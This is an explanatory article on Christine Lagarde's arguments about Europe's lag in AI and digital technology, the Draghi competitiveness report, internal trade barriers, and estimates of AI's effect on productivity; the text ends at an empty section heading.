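# Christine Lagarde on Europe's lag in AI and the Draghi competitiveness report

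## The Draghi report and Lagarde's 2024 account of why Europe lags

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB) since 2019, has argued since 2024 that Europe trails the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) and digital technology, and that Europeans will lose part of their prosperity if governments do not act. Most of the remedy she recommends comes from *The future of European competitiveness*, known as the Draghi report, which Mario Draghi, her predecessor at the ECB and a former prime minister of Italy, published on 9 September 2024. Lagarde adopted its diagnosis within three days.

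### What an ECB president can ask for

The ECB sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. The EU treaties give it one primary task, price stability, which the bank takes to mean inflation of 2% over the medium term. It cannot tax or legislate. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws on insolvency, stock-market supervision or AI, which then go through the European Parliament and the national governments. When Lagarde calls for structural reforms, meaning changes to the rules under which an economy works, she is asking others to act. At a press conference on 12 September 2024, she was asked whether the bank would adjust its policy to help Draghi's plan. She answered that the bank would stick to price stability and that structural reforms "are the responsibility of the governments" (Lagarde and de Guindos, 2024, *Monetary policy statement*).

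It is debatable whether Lagarde should be asking at all. The treaties shield the ECB from political instruction because its task is narrow. A president who uses the office's standing to press for particular laws, or for a particular way of funding them, weakens that protection by intervening in questions that belong to elected politicians. Lagarde partly concedes this. At a hearing on 30 September, recorded in the European Parliament's *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank* (2024), she described what she would tell heads of government about venture capital and insolvency law, then added that she was "a little bit stepping out of my role".

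Members of the Parliament pressed Lagarde harder on trade on 4 December. She had suggested in a newspaper interview that the EU buy more American goods to head off tariffs. In the transcript of that hearing, the European Parliament's *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank* (2024), Auke Zijlstra objected that this advice conflicted with the EU's own energy and defence plans. Eero Heinäluoma, a social democrat otherwise friendly to the bank, asked whether she had shown a white flag before negotiations had begun, and whether she had coordinated with the Commission. She denied showing a white flag but did not answer the question about the Commission.

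Her defence rests on productivity growth, the yearly rise in output per hour worked. If workers produce more each hour, firms can pay them more without raising prices; otherwise, pay rises add to costs. According to the bank's September 2024 figures, pay per employee was growing at 4.3% a year in the second quarter, and labour cost per unit of output at 4.6%. The difference implies that productivity, here measured per worker, fell by about 0.3%. Had productivity been growing at 1%, the same pay rises would have added roughly 3.3% to unit costs, and the bank would have faced less inflation.

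That is a good argument for caring about productivity, but a poor guide to where a central banker should stop, since almost anything a government does eventually affects productivity. Lagarde used similar reasoning in December, when she told members that the price-stability objective "in and of itself" justified taking climate change into account, without appealing to the secondary objectives that the treaty ranks below price stability. The defence is strongest for capital-market reforms, where the ECB has expertise and a direct interest in how its rate decisions reach firms, and much weaker for advice on buying American gas.

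### What Draghi found and proposed

Draghi begins with the gap between American and EU gross domestic product (GDP), which widened from just over 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023 at 2015 prices. He adds in a footnote that such numbers are only indicative, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. Adjusted for price differences between the two economies, the 2023 gap is 12%. The gap per head, on the same adjusted basis, rose only from 31% to 34%, because the American population grew faster. Lower productivity explains about 70% of the gap per head.

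Output per hour in the EU rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, but has since fallen below 80%. Draghi attributes the decline to the first digital revolution, when Europe created few technology companies and did not spread digital tools well through the rest of its economy. He also reports that, excluding the technology sector, EU productivity growth over the past twenty years has roughly matched the American rate. Taken at face value, this finding weakens the second part of his explanation, because it implies that most of the gap comes from producing less technology and relatively little from failing to use it.

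Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, criticized the report on roughly this point. Its analysts thought Draghi had identified the core of Europe's digital weakness, but they found his recommendations less convincing, partly because he starts from a narrow definition of digital industries that covers only 5.5% of EU GDP. They object that digital technology is useful across the whole economy.

About 70% of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and similar products, had come from the United States since 2017. Three American companies held more than 65% of the European cloud market, and the largest European operator had 2%. ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) reported that 61% of funding for leading AI start-ups went to American companies, 17% to Chinese ones and 6% to businesses in the EU. According to Heise's *Draghi competition report*, only 11%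 of EU companies were using AI, and Draghi warned that Europe risked complete dependence on models designed abroad. His 2024 report nonetheless treats American supply as part of the answer to Europe's lag, and recommends low trade barriers with the United States in digital goods and services so that Europe keeps its access to the latest models and processors.

HSF Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*, a law firm's summary, puts the additional investment needed at €750–800 billion a year, or 4–5% of EU GDP. By comparison, Draghi notes, the Marshall Plan of 1948–51 supplied 1–2% of the GDP of the countries that received it. Private investors have historically provided about four fifths of investment in the EU, but he doubts that they could finance most of this increase without public support. He therefore concludes that some common funding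 will be necessary for "key European public goods, such as breakthrough innovation", and he would extend it to defence and cross-border power grids if political and institutional conditions allow. In practice, common funding means bonds that the EU issues in its own name, as it did to pay for the recovery from the pandemic.

Christian Lindner, then Germany's finance minister, rejected common borrowing on the day the report came out. Germany has long objected that joint debt makes taxpayers in one country liable for spending in another. Draghi's defenders replied that he had never proposed to borrow the full €800 billion. That is true, since most of the money would be private, but it does not answer Lindner, who objected to joint debt of any size.

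Another criticism accepts the diagnosis but disputes how much public money is needed. The Irish Times' *How can Europe close its innovation gap with the US?* (2024) warned against the belief that Europe will fall hopelessly behind unless it finds hundreds of billions in extra public subsidies. American research spending is higher because American companies in frontier sectors spend more.

Other critics complained that Draghi had consulted big business and the core countries too much, and trade unions, civil society and Central and Eastern Europe too little. Draghi does write that unions, employers and civil society must help build agreement on the changes, and he wants European welfare states to cushion the effects. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because it concerns how governments should carry out a programme he had already written.

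The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* challenges Draghi's account of AI by tracing it back to 1993, when Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, was already blaming Europe's troubles on too little investment in high technology. Draghi anticipated part of this criticism by insisting that competitiveness should mean higher productivity, not a contest for market share. Still, European leaders have repeated this diagnosis for thirty years, so it needs some explanation of why the earlier remedies failed.

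Politicians were also split. Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes Mario Draghi's report* describes a debate on 17 September in which members generally welcomed the proposals but disagreed about the main ones.

### What Lagarde endorsed, and in what words

At the press conference of 12 September, Lagarde's prepared statement mentioned the report in one sentence, alongside Enrico Letta's report on the Single Market, the EU's common market of 27 countries in which goods, services, people and capital should move freely. She praised Draghi's work more warmly when a journalist asked how much rate cuts could do for an economy whose problems were structural. She called it "a formidable report" whose diagnosis was "severe, but which is just in our view", though she said the bank had not had time to go through all of it. She said the proposals could be extremely helpful and singled out the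 capital markets union, the long-running project of merging the EU's national capital markets into one. Euronews (2024) reported structural reform as the core message of the press conference, but this overstates its prominence, since most of the transcript concerns interest rates and the report comes up only in that one sentence and three answers.

Lagarde went a little further before the Parliament on 30 September. She called Draghi's diagnosis "very clear" and said Europe should use all means to close the gaps in innovation and productivity, including the "28th regime", an optional common rulebook alongside the 27 national ones. She knew the idea was unpopular in parts of the EU institutions but said there was no time to rule it out. On 4 December, she said she "totally" concurred with Draghi's diagnosis. This was her strongest phrase of the autumn, made as an aside while answering Zijlstra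 about energy and American imports.

In 2024 Lagarde endorsed Draghi's diagnosis three times, without reservation, and backed particular proposals as they came up, but she did not adopt his programme as a whole. Her emphasis had shifted a year later, when LaPresse's *ECB Lagarde one year on from Draghi's report* (2025) quoted her calling it essential to follow up on the report's recommendations.

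### The Paris speech, step by step

Lagarde gave her fullest account that year in *The economic and human challenges of a transforming era* (Lagarde, 2024), a speech on technology and the welfare state at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris on 18 November. She does not name Draghi in the text or footnotes, but she repeats his diagnosis and some of his wording. Her sentence on Europe's share of the top technology companies matches his word for word, and her lines on the EU's shrinking share of world trade follow his closely. Both also cite a finding that Draghi had taken from ECB staff, that China competes directly with euro area exporters in nearly two fifths of sectors, up from a quarter in 2002.

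The argument starts from what Lagarde called the "middle technology trap". The term comes from *EU Innovation Policy*, a 2024 report by Fuest, Gros and other economists, including the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole. It describes an economy whose companies keep doing their research in mature industries. Governments in the EU and the United States both spend around 0.7% of GDP on research and development, but businesses spend 1.2% in the EU and 2.3% in the United States. Roughly half of the European business money goes into middle-technology industries, above all cars, while 85% of the American money goes into high technology such as software and drugs. Comparing research spending with sales, Fuest and colleagues attribute 60% of the 2022 gap to this difference in industries and 40% to higher American spending across industries in general.

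As evidence of the trap, Lagarde said that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European. The Next Web (2024) names two of them, the chip-machine maker ASML and the software company SAP. Neither she nor Draghi gives a source for the count or explains how they rank the companies. Draghi also gives a more useful measure, which Lagarde left out. Between 2013 and 2023, the EU's share of global technology revenue fell from 22% to 18%, while the American share rose from 30% to 38%. The decline is clear, but it began from a much stronger position than the company count suggests.

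Lagarde said Europe is in the trap because its digital market is too fragmented to give companies scale and its capital markets are too weak to carry savings to entrepreneurs. She ruled out a shortage of talent, ideas or savings. Fuest and colleagues complain instead that the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for new technology, spends too much on "perceived capital market imperfections" and too little on breakthrough research. They would give scientists more of the decisions and move existing money, without increasing the EU budget. The two accounts can both be true. But if the economists are right about which cause comes first, Lagarde's remedy would disappoint, because there would be too few frontier projects worth backing with more venture capital.

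Lagarde's evidence on savings is stronger, though it has limits. More than a third of EU savings, about €11.5 trillion, is in cash and low-yielding deposits, compared with about a tenth in the United States. She said that up to €8 trillion could move into long-term investments. She gave no source for this figure, but it appears to assume that Europeans would reduce the share they hold in cash and deposits to the American level. If €11.5 trillion is a third of the total, a tenth would be about €3.5 trillion, which leaves €8 trillion to invest. This is also a one-off sum, so it is not directly comparable with annual investment needs.

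At the September hearing, Ľudovít Ódor, a liberal member, asked Lagarde why Europeans keep so much in deposits, and pointed out that fragmented markets are easier to fix than risk aversion. Lagarde agreed that "we need to understand and to assess why that is". She mentioned a lack of attractive savings products, anxiety, and a possible lack of "entrepreneurial DNA". The answer matters because a capital markets union can give a saver in Lisbon a low-cost European fund to buy, but the saver may still prefer the bank. Banks lend deposits out, though seldom to a young company with no profits and no collateral.

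Lagarde went straight from the savings figures to the claim that "as a result" most technology investment in Europe comes from American venture capitalists. Her footnote puts their share at 55% and that of EU investors at 15%. These are the weakest figures in the speech, because the footnote gives no source or year, doesn't define technology investment and leaves 30% unaccounted for. It also measures EU investors against investment in Europe, so if Europe here includes Britain, the EU share will look smaller than it is. The exact split shouldn't be relied on until someone can trace it, though the general picture of dependence on American money fits what Draghi reports about AI start-ups.

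Lagarde inferred from slower productivity growth that Europe's ability to generate income "is diminishing". That is too strong, because productivity is still growing, only slowly. But Draghi's report projects that by 2040 the EU's workforce will be shrinking by close to two million people a year. If output per hour keeps growing at 0.7% a year, its average since 2015, that will just about hold GDP constant until 2050. With flat GDP and more pensioners, Lagarde's conclusion does follow that tax revenue will weaken, debt ratios will rise, and governments will have to choose between welfare, defence and climate policy.

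She put the need at more than €1 trillion a year for climate, innovation and defence, citing an ECB blog post from June 2024. Her figure is hard to compare with Draghi's, although it looks about a quarter larger. Lagarde spoke of what governments will need to spend, while Draghi counts additional investment from both private and public sources. At the September hearing, she had used a different figure, more than €700 billion.

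On remedies, she said that barriers to trade inside the EU hold output about 10% below its potential. The figure comes from a 2019 Commission paper. Draghi also cites it, but with the qualifier "according to one estimate", which Lagarde omitted. She also cited International Monetary Fund estimates that express the same barriers as tariffs, and she used these regularly in her 2025 speeches.

The second half of Lagarde's Paris speech is about people. Drawing on a 2023 ECB working paper, she said that in the case of "a broad and unchecked expansion of AI", about a quarter of jobs in European countries face high exposure to automation and a further third face moderate exposure. Exposure here means how far AI could take over the tasks in a job, not when that would happen or how many jobs would be lost. Draghi had sounded calmer at the launch of his report, where he said that AI in Europe had so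 far enhanced labour more than it had replaced it (Euronews, 2024). The two statements are consistent, since Draghi was describing AI's effects so far and Lagarde its potential effects.

Lagarde expected the workers who adapt fastest to gain the most, which could widen inequality, so she wanted an overhaul of adult training. Only about a third of adults had taken part in training in 2016, and the rate had barely risen since. Her footnote on missing digital skills gives "42% and 37% respectively" without naming the two groups.

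### Common debt

In Paris, Lagarde asked Europeans to act as a single large economy and to pool resources where their priorities closely agree, "like defence and the green transition". She did not specify a sum or a funding instrument. Her list left out breakthrough innovation, Draghi's first example of something that needs joint funding, which is odd in a speech about falling behind in technology. It also left out his proposals on industrial policy and merger control, and his complaint about the burden of regulation.

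In Parliament in September, Giovanni Crosetto, a conservative, asked Lagarde whether European debt could provide the safe asset that a capital markets union needs. She called it "reductive" to judge the 380-page Draghi report by its passage on joint debt. She said the EU's existing bonds worked fairly well and left decisions on future issuance to the institutions in charge. The ECB's Governing Council, which sets its policy, had backed a joint fiscal capacity, meaning common spending through a central budget, but she distinguished this from joint debt.

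By December she was less careful. In her opening statement she said that well-defined joint EU investments would raise potential growth. When Carla Tavares, a Portuguese social democrat, mentioned a government newly open to common borrowing, Lagarde said "the more, the happier" of member states that came round to common financing, whether through a fiscal capacity or joint debt. Later in the same hearing, Fabio De Masi asked whether Germany should do more about its public investment needs, and she answered "Yes." By the end of the year she was close to Draghi on the principle of common financing, but in 2024 she never put an amount on it or demanded it herself.

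## 2025: the call for European independence

In late 2024 Lagarde had suggested that Europeans buy more American goods to head off tariffs, but by the spring she wanted Europe to depend less on America. On 31 March 2025, two days before Donald Trump's "Liberation Day", when he was due to announce sweeping tariffs, she told France Inter radio that she saw "the start of a march towards independence", according to Reuters' *Trump's tariffs mean Europe must take control of its future* (2025). The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in the same interview she called this an "existential moment" for Europe and thought Europeans would negotiate better if they showed that they "won't just roll over". In May she described the upheaval of Trump's return as "an opportunity more than a threat" in the ECB's *Interview with La Tribune Dimanche* (2025).

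Lagarde's 2024 case for reform applied even if no other power was hostile, because fragmented markets would make Europe poorer whoever governed in Washington. From the spring of 2025, much the same reforms were also meant to give other powers fewer ways to threaten Europe.

### Card payments and the digital euro

On 2 April, hours before the tariff announcement, Lagarde repeated the phrase on Irish radio and explained it. The Irish Times' *Trump tariffs* (2025) quoted her as saying that Europe should regain "a degree of independence that we don't have", and she listed defence, trade and finance. Technology was not on her list, but it came up when she discussed payments. According to Wilson's *Europe must end reliance on US technology* (2025), she pointed out in the same broadcast that card and phone payments in Europe typically run through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal or Alipay, which are all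 American or Chinese.

When a customer in Madrid pays by card, an American company's network usually carries the message that authorises the payment, even if the customer's bank and the shop's bank are both Spanish. If that company stopped serving Europe, the card would not work even though the money was still in the account. Lagarde wanted to "make sure there is a European offer", adding "Just in case", but she did not predict such a cutoff and acknowledged that the companies follow EU rules. Wilson's headline presents this as a demand to end all reliance on American technology, which goes well beyond her quoted words.

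Her remedy is the digital euro, an electronic form of cash that the ECB would issue. Lagarde (2025), in *Stability through balance*, a speech in Paris on 15 September, called it "a sovereign alternative to foreign payment systems" and complained that it was still waiting for a law. The ECB's role as issuer makes Lagarde better informed about payments than about chip factories, but also an interested party. The danger of relying on foreign networks does not by itself show that the alternative should be public money, since European banks could also build one.

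### What Lagarde means by autonomy and independence

Wilson wrote that Lagarde wanted the EU to become "more self-sufficient". In two speeches that September she described something different.

In *Building European autonomy*, a dinner speech to lawyers in Frankfurt on 1 September, Lagarde (2025) defined autonomy as Europe's ability "to act collectively, guided by its own values and interests". She thought the European version unusual because it belongs to a group of states that share some of their powers, not to a single sovereign, and because the EU treaties tie it to international law. So Europe may favour its own interests, but only within trade and financial agreements it has signed. It may argue for changing those agreements but cannot reinterpret them alone. She said the success of autonomy "should not be judged by how much Europe can do alone", and that a Europe self-reliant in technology,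 defence and the economy would be a stronger partner.

In a much less reassuring speech two weeks later, at the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, Lagarde argued that countries had once protected their independence with armies, and after 1945 increasingly with shared rules. Now they need what she called "system power", the ability to manage the dependencies that common infrastructure and technology create. A large market is not enough, because a country that controls one critical material or technology can make stronger threats than a partner with a far larger market. For example, when the United States raised tariffs, China retaliated at choke points in American supply chains.

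Her European examples begin in 2018, when Washington warned European companies that they would lose access to American finance unless they stopped doing business with Iran. Russia used its gas to try to deter Europe from retaliating over Ukraine. This failed, but by her estimate Europe lost five quarters of growth. In the 2025 trade talks, she said, some governments seemed to settle for a weaker deal because they worried about American support for Ukraine. The last case supports her argument best, because military weakness hurt Europe in a negotiation about trade, where it is strong.

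Independence in this sense means that nobody can gain by coercing Europe. Lagarde said that Europe "cannot – and should not – reshore everything", and wanted instead to reduce "asymmetric dependencies", in which one side would suffer much more than the other from a break. By that standard, Europe could keep buying American chips as long as American chipmakers still needed Dutch machines to make them. She also proposed keeping the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization at the centre where possible, and otherwise forming smaller coalitions to secure raw materials, advanced chips and digital infrastructure.

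Lagarde's own words for her aim are "autonomy", "independence" and, in November, "open strategic autonomy". "European independence" is a fair label, but the exact phrase does not appear in either of her September speeches or in the one she gave in Frankfurt that November.

Lagarde argued that Europe needs scale for both control and growth. She said American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, while European ones produced three. (Her footnote cites the 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, but she presumably meant the 2025 edition, since the count covers all of 2024.) She blamed national policies for this gap and for similar ones in chips and batteries. In her view, no single European country is big enough to raise a competitive firm in these industries, so each must either pay for "costly, second-rate domestic products" or stay dependent. Pooling their efforts would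 let European countries avoid both outcomes and raise productivity.

That works if pooling does produce competitive firms. Until it does, the two aims conflict, because gaining control means paying extra for a European model or cloud service instead of buying the best one available, which would do more for growth. Lagarde knew that other governments were making this trade-off, and said of Chinese and American industrial policy that "efficiency is not the goal". But she never said how much growth Europe should give up for control, or which dependencies it should tackle first.

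### An economy built for a disappearing world

In *From resilience to strength*, a speech to bankers in Frankfurt on 21 November, Lagarde (2025) brought the argument back to the domestic economy. She said Europe's growth model was "geared towards a world that is gradually disappearing". In the two decades before the pandemic, the EU's external trade rose from 26% of GDP to 43%, while the American share rose from 23% to 26%. In mid-2023, ECB staff expected exports to grow by about 8% over the next two years. Exports did not grow, and the economy grew by 2.3% instead of 3.6%.

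Lagarde added savings to the list of dependencies. Euro area residents hold €6.5 trillion in American shares, about twice as much as at the end of 2015. She said this was rational, since American markets had returned roughly five times as much as European ones since 2000. But it finances productive American companies, which widens the gap and draws more savings to America. In 2024 she had described these savings as idle money in bank deposits; by 2025 she was saying that some of them also financed Europe's competitors.

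On materials, she cited ECB research finding that more than 80% of large euro area firms are within three intermediaries of a Chinese supplier of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Large firms have many suppliers, which have many suppliers of their own, so three steps connect a firm to a great many others. The measure shows how far a stoppage could spread but is a poor guide to how much output would be lost. Her other example, a shortage of car chips that had shown how one choke point can stall whole industries, is better evidence because the disruption actually happened.

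Lagarde then said that the Single Market had "stood still" since 2019, especially in digital technology, AI and capital markets. The ECB study behind much of the speech offers some evidence to the contrary. Bernasconi, Cordemans and colleagues (2025) found in *What is the untapped potential of the EU Single Market?* that, among services, trade costs had fallen fastest in finance and in information and communication, by 10 and 9 percentage points between 2005 and 2023. Those categories are broader than hers and the period is longer, so she may still be right about AI and about recent years.

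Most of her proposed reforms came from Draghi and Letta, who she had said in Paris had "already said everything there is to say" on the internal market. She wanted countries to accept each other's rules, so that a service lawful in one could be sold in all, and to do the same for digital identities and credentials. She also wanted majority voting on matters such as tax, where any government can now block a decision. A company selling cloud services across the EU has to deal with 27 VAT systems, a cost that large American firms can absorb more easily than a European start-up can. She again backed the 28th regime, beginning with company law, and pointed out that the EU trademark has worked this way alongside national trademarks since 1993.

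Lagarde said that none of this needs a new treaty, only political will. That is true of majority voting, since the existing treaties let governments give up the veto in a given area. But every government must agree to the switch, including those that value the veto most.

In Paris in 2024, Lagarde had left innovation off her list of things Europeans should pay for together. In *Fiscal policy and growth in Europe* (Lagarde, 2025), her Vienna speech the day after the one in Frankfurt, she named research and development alongside defence as things to pay for together, with the physics laboratory CERN as the model. She put additional spending needs at €1.2 trillion a year until 2031.

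### Internal barriers as a tariff

The most quoted claim in this debate is that Europe imposes tariffs on itself. IMF staff estimated that the cost of trading between EU countries is equivalent to a tariff of 44% on manufactured goods and 110% on services. Draghi used the goods figure in a newspaper article in February 2025. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, used both in her State of the Union address that September, giving the goods figure as 45%, according to glozematrix's *Claims about the EU's internal trade barriers are overblown*. In Frankfurt, Lagarde instead cited ECB figures of about 65% for goods and 100% for services.

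Nobody levies these tariffs. Economists infer them from a gravity model, so called because it predicts more trade between two places the larger their economies are and the closer they lie. They compare how much a country trades with its neighbours and how much it trades with itself, and adjust for size, distance, common language and the like. Whatever shortfall remains they attribute to the border. They then ask what tariff would have reduced trade by that much, which depends on how sharply buyers react to price:

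tariff equivalent = (domestic trade ÷ cross-border trade)^(1/elasticity) − 1

Suppose that after all adjustments firms trade ten times as much at home as across the border. With an elasticity of 5, meaning that a 1% rise in cost reduces trade by about 5%, the border is equivalent to a 58% tariff. With an elasticity of 7.8, the equivalent tariff is 34%. Both elasticities are plausible. The IMF (2025) used 5 when it compared EU countries with American states, and Bernasconi and colleagues use 7.8 for services.

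The main objection, ahead of the choice of elasticity, is that the method counts people's preference for local products as a trade barrier. The economist Bini Smaghi (2025), in *Europe's Internal Tariffs*, gave the example that Italians mostly drink Italian wine and the French mostly drink French wine. The IMF's economists had called their numbers upper bounds for this reason. The problem is worse in services. Glozematrix, a blogger who reports having no training in economics, noticed that the IMF's average includes a barrier of roughly 190% for real estate, which mostly reflects people's desire to live near their jobs and families.

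Bini Smaghi also complained that the IMF had not disclosed its data, and that its average mixed old members with newer ones, where frictions should be higher. The second complaint is weaker, because Keith Head and Thierry Mayer, the economists he relies on, put the goods barrier in 2017 at 13% among the 15 older members and only 8% among all 28. Their estimates still support his main point, since they are a fraction of the IMF's. Bernasconi and colleagues list estimates for goods ranging from that 8% to 60%.

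The comparison with America is also uncertain. The IMF said in a November 2025 note that the trade data needed for such a comparison do not exist for American services. Its *Reforming under pressure Europe’s agenda for robust growth and higher productivity* (2026) still described the 44% and 110% costs as two to three times those between American states.

In Frankfurt Lagarde said that the barriers would never disappear completely, because tastes differ and some products cannot easily be traded across borders. A footnote cited an article by Head and Mayer titled "No, the EU does not impose a 45% tariff on itself". She was less careful three weeks later, when Euronews quoted her on "self-inflicted tariffs" of 110% on services and 60% on goods, which she found "staggering". Euronews attributed the figures to the ECB, but they match outside estimates that the ECB's economists had only listed.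 The bank's own final figures were 95% for services and 67% for goods.

In a more useful but less noticed part of the ECB study, Bernasconi and colleagues estimated what would happen if every EU member traded as easily with the others as the Netherlands does. Barriers would fall by about 8 points for goods and 9 for services, and welfare would rise by 1.3% and 1.8% respectively. These gains matter, but they are far smaller than a 100% tariff suggests. Lagarde cited the Dutch comparison, saying that countries need "merely" reach that level and that a quarter of the improvement would offset the damage from American tariffs. Yet the full improvement is about as much as the EU managed in the past two decades, so at that pace a quarter of it would take five years or more. Bernasconi and colleagues also say the offset would come only in the long run, whereas the tariff damage falls between 2025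 and 2027.

Bini Smaghi thought the real obstacle was national rules that stop companies from growing. The IMF's simulations also suggest that domestic policies matter more than trade barriers. Halving the gap with the United States in trade barriers would raise EU productivity by about 1.8%, while halving the gaps in countries' domestic policies would raise productivity by 4.9% in the richer members and 6.4% in the central, eastern and south-eastern ones.

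### What governments have carried out

In September 2025 the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, published an audit of the Draghi report's 383 recommendations. The council judged that the EU had fully carried out 43 of them (11%), partly carried out 77, started work on 176 and left 87 untouched. Progress was greatest in raw materials, where about a third of the recommendations were complete, and transport, where about a quarter were. Little or nothing was complete in digitalisation, energy and clean technology. The count gives a minor technical change the same weight as common borrowing, so it is a rough guide to how much of the programme exists. But the lack of progress in digitalisation is especially bad for Lagarde's case, because she thinks Europe is poorest and most exposed there.

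At a conference that month to mark the report's first year, von der Leyen said every member state had endorsed it. Draghi said every problem he had described had got worse. He called again for common debt to fund common projects, and for a pause in applying some of the EU's AI rules.

Governments acted on some of what Lagarde had asked for. In December 2025 the Commission presented a central part of its plan to integrate capital markets. In January 2026 the finance ministers of Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands met to advance the plan and to promote the digital euro and independent European payment systems.

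Draghi evidently did not think this was enough. On 24 August 2026 he and Patrick Collison, the Irish co-founder of the American payments company Stripe, announced the Rhine Group, an association of about 55 economists, entrepreneurs and former policymakers who will choose priorities among the report's proposals and press governments to adopt them. Its executive director, Luis Garicano, who had worked on the report, said at the launch that the reform agenda had stalled. Critics complained that the group had too few members from Eastern Europe, a complaint others had made about the report two years earlier.

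## April 2025 to February 2026: adopting AI rather than building the leading models

Lagarde's call for independence left open whether Europe had to build its own AI, but in the spring of 2025 she seemed to think it did. In *The transformative power of AI*, her speech opening an ECB conference in Frankfurt on 1 April, Lagarde (2025) said Europeans could no longer be sure of "frictionless access" to technology developed overseas, which strengthened the case for Europe "to establish itself at the technological frontier". She said scarce venture capital was holding back European foundation models, and wanted more data centres, simpler digital rules and faster permits.

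Lagarde did not claim to know whether AI would remake work within a few years or spread as slowly as earlier technologies. But she thought Europe should act as if a revolution were coming, because it was still suffering from its slow start with the internet. This reasoning is sound for power grids and worker training, which would be useful even if AI disappointed. It is weaker for foundation models, because most of the money spent on a model that loses to its rivals cannot be recovered.

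Much of the address was about workers. As in Paris, Lagarde said roughly a quarter of them were highly exposed to AI. She also cited International Labour Organization estimates that about 5% of jobs in advanced economies are candidates for heavy automation and over 13% for augmentation, in which AI changes the job but keeps the worker. Even with augmentation, she expected inequality to rise. Early studies had found that AI helped weaker workers most, but she pointed to newer ones, on scientific research, running a business and investing, in which the strongest performers gained most. Her warning may still prove right, but the evidence for it was weaker than she thought. The month after the address, MIT disowned the paper on scientific research, saying it had no confidence in the data. A year later the ECB's chief economist, Lane (2026), in *AI and the euro area economy*, called the evidence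 on whether AI favours the highly skilled "very mixed".

### The second-mover argument

By the autumn Lagarde no longer wanted Europe to compete for the best models, though she did not mention this change in her speech in Bratislava on 24 November. The speech, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025), had the same main title as April's. In it she said that Europe had "missed the opportunity to be a first mover in AI" but could still be a "strong second mover" by deploying AI "across the board" instead of trying to build better models than the leaders.

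A second mover lets others pay for the invention and competes on how well it uses the result. Lagarde cited *The smart second mover*, an essay by Luis Garicano, who later became director of the Rhine Group, and the investor Jesús Saa-Requejo. They compare Europe to nineteenth-century America and Germany, which grew rich on technology that Britain had developed first. More recent evidence comes from Lane, who says that payments from the euro area to owners of intellectual property in the United States rose fivefold in a decade. He takes this as a sign that investment in the leading countries also raises productivity elsewhere. The payments are also a growing cost for the followers.

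Lagarde next argued that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies. Electricity took about thirty years to have a clear effect across the economy, because companies had to build grids, redesign factories and move workers into new tasks. AI runs on devices people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. Lane reports that the share of euro area employees using it at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, a level that personal computers and the internet took about a decade to reach. This supports her claim as far as initial use is concerned, but much of electricity's delay came from redesigning factories, and firms still have to make equivalent changes for AI.

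She also expected AI to speed up research, citing protein structures as an example. Scientists had resolved about 200,000 in fifty years, and AI predicted more than 200 million in about one year. A predicted structure is not equivalent to one worked out in the laboratory, but it often helps biologists decide where to look. She also compared Moore's Law with the compute used for AI models, which doubles every six months. This comparison is less helpful because Moore's Law is about better chips, whereas AI companies have also increased compute by buying far more of them.

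Finally, Lagarde argued that Europe has a wider range of businesses that could use AI. The ten largest listed American companies make up about 40% of the US stock market and come from four sectors, while Europe's top ten make up no more than 18% of its market and come from almost twice as many sectors. These figures cover only the largest listed companies, and the American economy as a whole is much more varied.

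### How much productivity AI could add

Lagarde took two scenarios from a 2024 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. If AI spreads through Europe as electricity did in the 1920s, productivity will grow about 1.3 percentage points a year faster. If it follows the American digital boom of the late 1990s, the boost will be 0.8 points. Over ten years these compound to

1.013^10 ≈ 1.14 and 1.008^10 ≈ 1.08,

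or roughly 14% and 8% more output per hour than without AI. On Europe's recent trend of 0.7% a year, an hour of work would produce about 7% more after a decade. With the boost it would produce 16% or 22% more.

Both scenarios assume that AI will matter about as much as electricity or computers did, which is the point in dispute. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, instead built his 2024 estimate up from individual tasks:

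productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

He put the share at just under 5% and the saving at about 14%, which gives a total gain of 0.66% over ten years. The gain in Lagarde's lower scenario would be larger than that in a single year.

| Estimate | Extra growth a year (percentage points) | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 0.07 | 0.66% |
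| ECB staff, slow adoption | about 0.2 | 2% |
| Bergeaud, for the euro area | 0.29 | 3% |
| ECB staff, fast adoption | 0.3–0.4 | 3–4% |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68 | 7% |
| Lagarde, like the US digital boom | 0.8 | 8% |
| Lagarde, like electricity | 1.3 | 14% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 16% |

The first five rows measure total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of all inputs. Output per hour would normally rise somewhat more, because firms that become more productive also invest more.

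Lagarde called 0.8 points a "lower bound", but Aghion and Bunel's own median estimate is lower. She had been more cautious in April, when she cited the economist Antonin Bergeaud's estimate of about 0.3 points before mentioning that Goldman Sachs expected 1.5. The ECB staff figures that Lane presented in March 2026 are close to Bergeaud's.

The estimates differ mainly because economists disagree about how much work AI will affect, and how soon. Acemoglu counted only tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years, and based his estimate of the cost savings on early experiments with chatbots. Models can now do many more kinds of work, so his inputs now look too low. ECB staff assumed that AI could affect 40–60% of GDP and raise productivity by 40% in the tasks it affects. In their scenarios, the speed of adoption makes the largest difference.

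The higher estimates also depend on whether AI accelerates invention. If it only makes existing tasks cheaper, productivity will rise to a new level and then grow at its old rate, but if it produces new ideas faster, growth could stay higher. Lagarde cited an estimate that AI-assisted research could double recent American productivity growth. The usual objection, which Lane calls the "weakest link" constraint, is that tasks AI cannot do will limit the gains from those it can. For example, a laboratory that designs drugs ten times faster still has to wait for clinical trials. The ECB staff range is the safer assumption for European budgets over the next few years. Lagarde's figures are possible only if firms adopt AI quickly and use it for much more than routine tasks such as drafting emails.

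### Do European firms use AI as much as American ones?

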